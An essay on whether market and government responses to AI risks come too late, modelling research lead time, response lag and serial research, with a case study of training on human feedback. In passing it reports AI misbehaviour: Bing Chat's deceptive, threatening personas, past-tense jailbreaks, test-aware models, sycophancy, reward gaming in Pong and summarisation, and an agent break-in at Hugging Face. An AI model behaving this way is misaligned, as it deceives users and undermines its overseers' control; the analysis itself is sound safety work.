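# Research lead times and the delay in market and government responses to AI risks

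## The argument that waiting for harm leaves too little time

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing those goals in by hand. Training adjusts billions of internal values until the system's outputs score well on a measurable objective, which usually captures only part of what the developers want. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who trains a model to predict the next word of a text but hopes for a product that answers questions accurately and helpfully. The safety training that developers add afterwards also has gaps, and researchers have gotten models to comply with harmful requests just by putting the requests in the past tense.

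How long people will have to close such gaps depends partly on how very powerful AI arrives. In a gradual takeoff, it follows systems that are already powerful and widely used, without a sudden jump. In a fast takeoff, which is the older picture, a system goes from laboratory curiosity to overwhelming capability within weeks or even hours, and the danger looks no more obvious a month beforehand than ten years earlier. Few people outside a small circle of worried researchers would then have had a reason to work on alignment. Many more would have one in a gradual takeoff, and a fair amount of optimism depends on this.

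### The hopeful view

Much of the hope that AI's faults will be fixed as they appear rests on ordinary commerce. A company that uses AI for customer service will find that the system sometimes invents product features, tells a customer how to do something illegal, or refuses reasonable questions because its training punished mistakes too heavily. These are small alignment failures, and they cost the company money. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, describes such a company. Its engineers recreate the conditions in which the system misbehaves, penalise bad answers and reward better ones, and the complaints subside. This much is a fair description of how the industry already works. In the story, some onlookers conclude that the market takes care of safety, since nobody can sell an unsafe product. Karnofsky disagrees because he suspects that such training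 may remove the faults people can see and leave others in place.

In hindsight, some techniques that alignment researchers proposed years in advance look like things an engineer would try anyway, such as using a current model to help check the next one, or having two models argue opposite sides while a person judges. If industry will do the simple versions unprompted, a researcher who worries about catastrophe should spend less time on them and more on working out what industry will miss.

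Government action is the other reason for hope. In 2023, when AI had harmed few people and had little effect on any economy, world leaders met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety, and the Biden administration issued an executive order on the subject. This gave some reason to doubt that politicians would ignore the problem until the end. If governments did that much in response to so little harm, they will presumably tighten the rules step by step as the systems grow stronger and the dangers become clearer, as they have for other technologies. The record since then is mixed, and the executive order is no longer in force, but the prediction was about the overall trend.

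### What firms and governments respond to

Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, in February 2023. Users soon found that it sometimes took on deceptive or aggressive personas and even threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that had led to them. Both decisions make commercial sense, since the company had to fix behaviour its customers could see, while a public report would mostly have helped others.

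The same incentives weaken once the harm moves away from the customer. As Bengio and colleagues point out, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when they fall on third parties. The victim of a faked intimate image never bought the image generator. Competition adds to this, because a firm that holds back a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. So the market does respond to alignment problems, but it responds to the ones that customers notice and at the time that they notice them. (Problems that nobody notices are a harder matter.)

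Legislators, too, tend to wait for harm, and sometimes defend waiting as a principle. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, in September 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. Casper and colleagues compare these statements to the testimony of a cancer doctor who in 1965 urged Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They argue that threatened industries have repeatedly used demands for more evidence to delay regulation on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

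That history explains some of the delay, but probably not all of it. Even a sincere legislator faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm. A major law also typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

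Newsom asked a group of academics for advice in the same month as the veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded that policy should draw on prediction, simulation and historical comparison as well as on harms already observed. For example, people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They use the early internet to show the damage that delay can do. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974 and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988, a graduate student at Cornell released the first computer worm. By then engineers had built the network on conventions that suited a small community whose members trusted one another, and those conventions still affect the cost of securing it. The report also describes cases, including seat belts and building codes, in which regulation protected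 people without stopping innovation.

Some people doubt that governments need a disaster before they act. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that AI differs from the usual examples because it threatens the politicians themselves, who could mostly wait safely in other cases. Governments grasped the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. The post adds that concern about AI has spread very fast since the start of 2026, and that lesser incidents can prompt action as a catastrophe would, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One reader replied that most people's beliefs on such matters are emotional and shift only after something visceral. Even when governments recognise a danger early, a remedy can be a long way off. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed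 to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the details.

### N years and N + 1

Safety research could finish too late even if the optimists are right that customers will complain, firms will react, legislators will act in good time, and alignment will get thousands of engineers and plenty of public money. If takeoff lasts N years and the research starts at the same time but takes N + 1 years, it finishes a year too late, whether N is two or twenty. A gradual takeoff gives people more time, but the extra time helps only if takeoff lasts longer than the research, and nobody knows how long the research will take.

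Many people can divide up parallel research and do it at once, but serial research has steps that must follow one another, so adding people does not shorten it much. An optimist can argue that the work a few people do before the takeoff hardly matters, because nearly all the hours spent on safety research will fall within the takeoff, when the field is large and rich. This argument is weaker the more of alignment research is serial.

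### The timing condition

A few definitions make the dispute easier to pin down. A problem bites when it first causes harm or cost that developers, customers or governments cannot ignore. Count the years from that moment. Four durations then matter:

- R, the response lag, is the time from when a problem bites to when developers or governments put serious effort into it.
- L, the research lead time, is the time from the start of serious work to a remedy that works.
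- A, the adoption time, is the time from a working remedy to its general use.
- W, the warning window, is the time from when a problem bites to when failing to solve it could do irreversible harm.

A response that waits for the bite puts a remedy into general use after R + L + A years. It succeeds if

R + L + A ≤ W

and slack is the margin by which it does so:

slack = W − (R + L + A)

If slack is negative, the response comes too late. The N + 1 objection is the special case in which the window is N, the research takes N + 1, and the world reacts and adopts the remedy instantly (R and A are both zero). Slack is then minus one for every N.

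Suppose, with invented but not absurd numbers, that a problem bites six years before it could do irreversible harm (W = 6). Developers need one year to take it seriously, five to find a remedy (L = 5) and one to get the remedy into general use (A = 1). That totals seven years, so slack is minus one. To finish in time, someone has to start the research by the day the problem bites, at least a year before developers would have started it. If L were two years, the total would be four, slack would be plus two, and developers could ignore the problem for two more years and still meet the deadline. In general, the latest safe date for starting research is W − L − A years after the problem bites.

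| Scenario (durations in years) | W | R | L | A | Slack | Latest start for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long research | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | −1 | the day of the bite |
| Short research | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +2 | 3 years after the bite |
| Long research, instant reaction | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | the day of the bite |
| Window and research both 6 years longer | 12 | 1 | 11 | 1 | −1 | the day of the bite |
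| Long research, shorter window | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | −3 | 2 years before the bite |

If the research takes five years, even an instant reaction only brings slack up to zero. Once L + A is greater than W, even an instant reaction comes too late, so somebody has to begin the research before there is any harm to respond to. The hopeful view is mostly a claim about R, that firms and governments will respond and perhaps respond quickly. The timing objection also depends on L, so someone can accept the hopeful view in full and still expect failure if L is long. Someone who thinks most alignment problems can be solved with a year or two of hard work may not worry much about slow governments.

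### What moves each duration

A needs to be counted separately from L because a solution can exist well before developers adopt it. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, report that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. They judge the science on sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature, with protection limited by standardisation and adoption. For a problem like that, L is largely over, and further research would do little to shorten the delay. Other problems still need research, including how to evaluate a model that can tell when someone is testing it, which Casper and Mindermann list as an open problem.

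A can be long even when nobody is stalling. Geologists took decades to accept that continents move. An alignment remedy may also have to reach every developer capable of building a dangerous system, including those whose careers depend on an approach that the remedy rules out.

R depends on how the harm appears. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on when warning events lead to action, lists among the conditions that the event be visceral, sudden and unexpected. If harm builds up slowly, people may get used to each change and never experience a moment that calls for a response. This is a problem for the hopeful view, which relies on gradual change to lengthen W, because gradual change may also lengthen R.

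The post's remaining condition is that the warning come while effective prevention is still possible. This requires W to be long enough, which nothing guarantees. Although *Warning shots* expresses confidence in governments, it accepts that a single AI incident could kill everyone without a lesser one coming first. If a problem's first serious harm is irreversible, W is zero and a reactive response cannot work. A gradual takeoff makes this less likely for alignment problems in general, but it could still happen with a particular one.

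W also shrinks when AI improves faster, because the window closes when AI reaches a certain level of capability. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI model completes half the time. Suppose irreversible harm becomes possible eight doublings of the time horizon after a problem starts causing harm. If each doubling takes nine months, W is six years, as in the first example. If each takes six months, W is four years and, with L unchanged, slack drops from minus one year to minus three. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, would lengthen W. At a year per doubling, W would be eight years and slack would be plus one. Shortening L would also increase slack, and AI itself might help do that.

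Research that begins before a problem causes harm may prepare for systems that nobody ends up building, and the evidence dilemma is worst when there is least to observe. But a mistaken research programme mostly wastes its own budget, while a mistaken binding rule can be hard to undo. Casper and colleagues argue on similar grounds that regulation should first help people identify and study the risks, since waiting for proof can prevent anyone from gathering it. Early work may be useful even if the world does wait for a shock. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a pessimistic version of this point: if people do use some AI disaster to change course, it will probably be because they were already worried.

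### Five dates for each case

None of this settles how large the numbers are. For that one has to look at real problems, from the flattery that chatbots learned from human feedback to the replacement of encryption that future computers could break. Each case has five dates to establish:

- first described: when someone set out the problem clearly in public
- first bite: when it caused harm or cost that people could not ignore
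- serious response: when developers or governments put real effort into it
- working remedy: when a remedy did the job
- general use: when most of those who needed the remedy had adopted it

R, L and A are the gaps between consecutive dates, starting from the first bite. The time between the first description and the first bite could have been used for an early start, but it is not counted in the slack. If serious work began before the first bite, R is negative, which increases the slack. If there is only a partial remedy, the last two dates are still open, and L is at least the time spent so far.

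## Why adding researchers may not shorten the work

The fear that safety research will finish late depends heavily on how much of the research is serial. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave a simplified example in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take one person five years each. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding people can't shorten any of them.

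The four long pieces can run side by side, so the project needs at least 25 years. If nobody wastes any time, the number of researchers matters as follows:

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |
| 4,000 | 25 |

Hiring more than 40 researchers does not shorten the work. Soares expects much waste in practice, and imagines 1,800 people spending ten years on the parallel part, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. Even then, they finish long before the four people working on the serial part.

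If powerful AI is 26 years away, forty researchers who start today will finish with a year to spare. If something brings powerful AI forward by two years, they have only 24 years and miss the deadline by one, with 960 of the 1,000 person-years done. Extra staff could have done 36 of the missing 40, which are parallel work, but not the last year of each of the four long pieces. Even if someone else had done all 900 parallel person-years, the researchers would still have missed the deadline. Soares was arguing against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work advances alignment even more. In his example, that trade is fatal if it gains parallel alignment work at the expense of serial time.

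The numbers are invented, though Soares considers 25 years fast for research of this kind. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to teams of people and AI systems, the indivisible part of a job limits how much dividing the rest can speed it up. One person would need 1,000 years for Soares's project and no team can do it in under 25, so the maximum speed-up is fortyfold. Real teams tend to fall short of their maximum because their members have to talk to each other. Under Brooks's law, the amount of communication grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190.

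Economists often assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns. In an equation that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses, the pace of technological progress is proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers and λ measures how well their efforts add up. If λ is 3/4, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and multiplying it by ten makes progress 5.6 times as fast. The equation implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) calls this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.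 A second research team can also end up repeating the first team's work, which adds almost nothing, just as a second copy of a blueprint would.

### Whether alignment research is serial

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had made a similar claim in 2013 in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI is "friendly AI", an older term for AI with goals that are good for people). He thought the most likely reason for failure was the "total serial research depth" of the safety problem. He also thought safety work needed more mathematics and insight, while developers could cobble together an unsafe AI from many separate parts, so extra people and computing power would help the unsafe project more. He concluded, with some discomfort, that slower economic growth might be good news, and wrote that he would prefer a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035.

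Soares gives two reasons why the chain of sequential work might be long. First, some of the work is finding the right concepts, and he doubts that anyone arrives at something like general relativity without going away for years to rethink the subject. Second, fields tend to grow up around concepts that are slightly wrong. A new generation then has to learn those concepts well enough to see what is wrong with them, while still being young enough to try something else. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however large the field becomes. But Soares considers one kind of alignment research, observing the behaviour of existing AI systems, to be mostly parallel, because many people can do it at the same time.

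One reader objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be the most serial work humans do, and that engineering is much easier to divide, as the rapid technological progress of wartime suggests. The reply in the same discussion was that the examples come from theory because alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, many engineers could help build the solution and improve it in small steps.

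So the two sides can agree about engineering and still disagree about whether alignment has reached the engineering stage, or needs to go through the earlier stage at all. Another reader suggested that a "craft" of alignment might be good enough, with methods that work on AI systems up to a certain level but no general theory. Researchers could then use the systems they had aligned to help align the next ones. This would replace one 25-year piece of work with many short ones, but they would still have to be done in order, each before developers built the next system. That is much easier to imagine in a gradual takeoff than in a fast one.

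A single subject can also include both serial and parallel research. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, looks like work a large team could share, but a reader of Soares's post pointed out that somebody first has to find a good way to interpret the current type of model, and that part may be serial. A reply in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, a short 2020 discussion thread, points to an interview in which Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, appears to deny that safety research is harder to divide than other AI research.

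Katja Grace argues in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, that serial work does not have to take a fixed number of calendar years. If people become more productive and the population stays about the same, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do a sequence of work that would otherwise have passed between several people, with each newcomer having to learn the subject first. Even conveniences such as self-driving cars would free up a few hours for thinking. On this view, economic growth helps serial research in particular, as would any tool that speeds up individual researchers, including AI. Such gains would help less if the delay comes from waiting for a new generation.

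### Researchers who do not "stack"

In 2023 Soares gave another reason to expect that hiring would not save much time. He wrote that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. People with the vision and drive to lead a research programme each start their own. He named Yudkowsky, Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy as people whose programmes did little to speed each other up. Assistants and operations staff might make one such leader twice as fast. Soares had tried several times to get leaders to work in the same direction, and had failed.

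He considers this healthy, since many fields began with individuals wandering off in different directions, but he worries about its effect on timing. If every approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, pursuing a hundred approaches at once would still take 30 years.

Some readers replied that this conclusion depends on every approach taking the same time. Suppose an approach takes 30 years on average but has the same chance of succeeding in any year, including the first. With *n* independent approaches, the first success then takes 30/*n* years on average, the same as for a team whose work stacks perfectly. A mixed case is probably more realistic, in which each approach needs at least 20 years, followed by a wait of this kind that averages ten. One approach still takes 30 years on average, but with ten approaches the first success still takes an average of 21 years.

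| Approaches | Always 30 years | No minimum, average 30 | Minimum 20, average 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 20.1 |

Economists have long made the kind of calculation shown in the middle column. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) studied projects with many possible approaches, each with a low but real chance of success, and found that trying more of them at once shortens the expected time under a variety of assumptions. The analysis assumes that people can identify many approaches. Soares thinks that few people can find a plausible approach to alignment, and that the workable approaches may not be visible to the first generation.

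Readers also questioned whether the lack of stacking has much to do with alignment. Good researchers are often poor managers, so a few failed attempts to unite them are not surprising. Academic journals require authors to build on earlier work, while researchers got more credit for new frameworks on the online forums where much of this work appeared. A failed approach can also save time, because the next person can read about it and start somewhere better. Soares's evidence is one person's experience of a small field, and he says others might succeed where he failed. Nobody in the discussion had a way to estimate the minimum time in the last column, which matters more than whether the leaders cooperate.

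### Starting early or waiting to see more

If the minimum time needed is long, somebody has to start early, when it is hardest to know what to work on. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, analysed this conflict in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, and called the difficulty of knowing early what will matter "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. The same effort would have been better directed later, when the danger was closer and easier to understand.

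Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. If addressing a danger requires a long series of discoveries, it may be worth beginning soon. Ord called serial depth "the factor that I am least certain of here". The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he could not say how many years of lead a research problem might need. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Labour spent on expanding the field or choosing its direction might be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that wins the subject enough academic respect to attract other researchers.

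In the surveys Ord was looking at, the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. A nearer date weakens the case for waiting, because it leaves less time to learn. The tenfold penalty also assumes that the later work is finished in time. In Soares's example, serial work started with 20 years left is worth nothing, so even a one-in-ten chance of having picked the right problem would justify an earlier start. Ord's guess is most convincing for parallel research, which people can delay with little loss.

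*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for some early work without relying on serial depth. The argument starts from uncertainty about when powerful AI will come. The paper divides the possibilities into "soon", within 20 years, and "later", in the 50 years after that, and asks which of the two a little extra safety work should aim at.

The value of that work is the probability of the scenario multiplied by the chance that the extra work makes the difference. To estimate the second factor, he assumed that when people do not know how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a single extra year is worth ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000. One more year of work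 today will hardly matter if AI comes late, because many more people will have worked on safety by then. It matters much more if AI comes soon, because the people working now will have done most of the safety work.

Written as a ratio, the model is

value(soon) / value(later) = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be (Ord's nearsightedness) and r is the total effort that the problem will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The soon scenario was less than a quarter as likely, but extra work on it was about three times as valuable.

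That model leaves out the possibility that work today will attract more workers later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built another, in which effort on each problem grows exponentially and a 1% increase in the total now keeps it 1% higher permanently. The terms for relevance and future effort drop out, leaving the probabilities and the amount of work already done on each problem. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Under this model, work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

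Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He concluded only that working on one scenario is not several orders of magnitude more valuable than working on the other, with weak support for more work on the soon scenario. The estimates are too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion. Five people's estimates of relative future effort ranged from 1.4 to 30, and combining the most extreme answers in the first model gives anything from about 0.1 to 150. He also warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the result substantially. He suspected that people neglect the soon scenario because few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

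The model adds up researcher-years without regard to their order. Some steps may have to wait for others, which would complicate the model. If the research takes 25 years in sequence, no amount of effort can finish it in time if AI arrives in 20 years, and an early start helps only if AI arrives later. If the sequence takes ten years, an early start may decide the outcome even if AI arrives in 20.

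In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) addressed the related question of how fast to spend money. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a human's.) In their model, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a single funder divides each year's spending between safety research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest of the money. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, without knowing when it will arrive. The best plan was usually to spend between 5% and 35% of the money a year, when actual funders were spending at most 3%. The highest rates were for cases where AGI was near and safety was hard.

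Diminishing returns are also part of the reason a late rush is expensive in the model. Under the default settings, research grows with spending to the power 0.3, so a funder who spends ten times as much in one year gets only about twice as much new research from it. A late rush can still help. When the funder learns that AGI is exactly one year away and can spend a fifth of its money in that year, the measure of success is 56% higher than without such a warning. The possibility of a warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, which the two modelers had not quite expected.

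Cook and Corlouer also varied how serial the research is. One setting makes each new piece of research more expensive as results accumulate, as if the field had narrowed to a few problems that only a few people could solve. The opposite setting makes it cheaper, as if earlier results had broken the problem into parts. Under both settings, the recommended spending was faster than under the neutral one. They found the serial result surprising and left the explanation to later work, so that result is weak support for any policy. Their range for this setting runs from strongly serial to strongly parallel, and Cook reports thinking about some of the roughly 40 inputs for no more than five minutes. The model also has no minimum duration for the research, so enough money can always get it done sooner, which Soares denies.

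### Safety work before the technology exists

All of these models assume that early research can succeed. Some critics think it cannot. They know of no case in which people accurately predicted how an important technology would behave, and made it safe, before it existed. Engineers normally learn about a technology's faults by building and using it. The critics add that anyone who understood an AI system well enough to control its goals in every situation would also know how to build one, so researchers cannot learn to control such a system before they know how to build it.

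Early work can reduce a danger without guaranteeing safety. A lack of successes in the historical record could mean either that early efforts fail or that people seldom make them. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* looks for past efforts that resemble work on AI risk. In the ideal example, the danger is new, the prediction is complicated, most respected scientists are unworried, and people act at least fifteen years ahead. Their solution has little other use, and they get only one attempt, with little feedback along the way.

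The best examples it offers involve the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and foresaw its use in explosives before anyone had discovered fission. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. In 1939 and 1940, Szilárd and his allies persuaded many scientists and journal editors to withhold research that might help Germany. The first nuclear weapons were built in 1945, eleven years after the patent. People often cite Szilárd as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. Grace investigated whether that is true in a case study introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015).

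AI Impacts judges how well such cases fit the description but leaves open whether the efforts worked. Szilárd's measures were also meant to keep knowledge from an enemy, and did nothing to make a bomb or a reactor safer. They are good evidence that a person can see a danger early and get governments and colleagues to act, but they do little to answer the critics' narrower claim about technical safety.

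The claim applies less strongly to alignment research today than to research done before capable AI systems existed. In a gradual takeoff, people can study weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. It is uncertain how much of what they learn will apply to the stronger ones. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, between 1% and 30% of the research on 2022 language models would still be useful.

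Even if the critics are right, their argument is not very reassuring. If the research can't begin until the dangerous system exists, and L + A is longer than the warning window, even the earliest possible start may be too late, so waiting is reasonable only if L is short.

### Evidence that a problem is serial

Most of this disagreement is about a quantity that people could measure, at least roughly. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time and recording how much further the larger groups get. He also suggests looking at a long series of past improvements, such as those in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. If the improvements work independently of one another, people could have found them all at the same time, but if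 each one helps much more in combination with the others, people probably had to find them in sequence.

Historians could check whether progress on real safety problems sped up when the field grew. This would be more informative than the length of a delay, since a problem can stay open for twenty years because only three people worked on it. If the number of researchers rose tenfold and results came much faster, the work was largely parallel. If the pace hardly changed, the work may have been serial, but the newcomers may also have been working on something else, or everyone may have been waiting for faster computers.

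The eventual remedy can also help show whether more researchers would have shortened the work. If it relied on a concept or method that did not exist when the work began and took years to develop, more staff at the start would probably not have helped much. Simultaneous discovery, which is common in the history of science, suggests the same thing, because groups that independently reach a result at about the same time were probably all waiting for the same earlier result. If the remedy used only ideas available from the beginning, the delay more likely came from too few people or too little interest, and a larger effort could have shortened it.

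## Training on human feedback and the flattery it produced

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote fluently but often did not do what people asked. It had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, where one request often follows another. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story ideas. By 2022 OpenAI had a remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first encountered it in ChatGPT. RLHF also contributed to a new problem called sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

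### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise a good result without being able to write a rule for it. A backflip is easy to judge but hard to define in terms of the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by having people compare results. Their method, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, is a loop:

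1. A simulated robot acts, at first randomly.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. The robot practises by trial and error, with the reward model's predictions as its score, and produces new clips for people to compare.

The reward model gives each clip a number r, and the numbers predict what a person will choose:

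P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clips A and B have the same score, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and at two points it is 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

With 700 comparisons per task, the system performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although it never saw the true score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The system matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of another. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a formula for the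 same trick by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

The low cost was the main result, because many researchers had assumed that training on human judgement would be far too expensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost $25. But people had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever. Dario Amodei, who worked on the project, acknowledged in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were limited to very simple environments.

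### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Two years later, OpenAI published its first version for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, using the choices of paid workers (labellers), who picked the best of four pieces of text. After just 5,000 comparisons on simple matters of style, people preferred the new model's text to the original's 86% of the time. Summaries went less well, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have used it as a quick check for accuracy. Labellers chose the same summary as the researchers only 46% of the time. Guessing would have given 25%, and the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

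A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) addressed this mostly through better management of the labellers. The team gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. Agreement reached 77%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two summaries. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons and used larger models in the style of GPT-3. Readers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable internal values) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

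Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used its scores to train the language model on 31,000 more prompts.

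Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should have used only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

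ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a Reuters report quoted in the discussion of Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Readers there also pointed out that text-davinci-002, an earlier commercial OpenAI model, had been trained to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly. Its successor, released a few days before ChatGPT, was instead trained against a reward model. So the full method may have taken about eight months to get from the InstructGPT paper into OpenAI's leading products. By mid-2023 it was a standard step in making a chatbot.

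### What set the pace

How long all this took depends on when one starts counting, because researchers had been using parts of the method for years.

| Starting point | Date | Time until the InstructGPT paper (March 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley and Terry's formula for paired comparisons | 1952 | 70 years |
| TAMER, a system that learns a reward from a human trainer | 2009 | 13 years |
| Wilson and colleagues' method for comparing short stretches of behaviour | 2012 | 10 years |
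| The OpenAI and DeepMind paper | June 2017 | 4 years 9 months |
| OpenAI's first version for language models | September 2019 | 2 years 6 months |

June 2017 is probably the fairest starting date for the research lead time, L. The earlier researchers worked on much simpler tasks, and Wilson and colleagues tested their method on simulated human answers. By 2017 two leading laboratories were working on the problem, partly because they worried about AI systems whose objectives did not match what people wanted. An earlier start would make L longer and the response lag, R, shorter by the same amount, so the slack would not change. The choice matters more when using this case to predict how long the next remedy will take.

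Very little of the delay came from waiting for a new idea. The formula for comparisons was old, and by 2012 people had combined comparisons with learning from rewards. Researchers still lacked reinforcement learning that worked with large neural networks in 2012, and a good language model in 2017. Christiano tried a prototype on language in 2017, using an older type of network, but the results were not promising enough to continue. He then hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but it took over a year longer. Böhm and colleagues also trained a summarising system on human ratings in 2019, independently of OpenAI, as one would expect if both groups had been waiting for the same advance in language models.

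So the work was partly serial, but the slowest step was progress in AI itself. More alignment researchers could not have sped that up much, except by working on capabilities. They might have shortened other steps, such as the year between the disappointing summaries of 2019 and the better ones of 2020, part of which was spent supervising labellers. This looks quite different from Soares's picture of a few people who need decades to find the right concepts, and fits better with the view that engineers make a technology safer by building it and seeing what goes wrong. But RLHF is an easy case for that view because its central idea already existed, so it provides little evidence about how long a problem would take if nobody yet had the idea for a solution.

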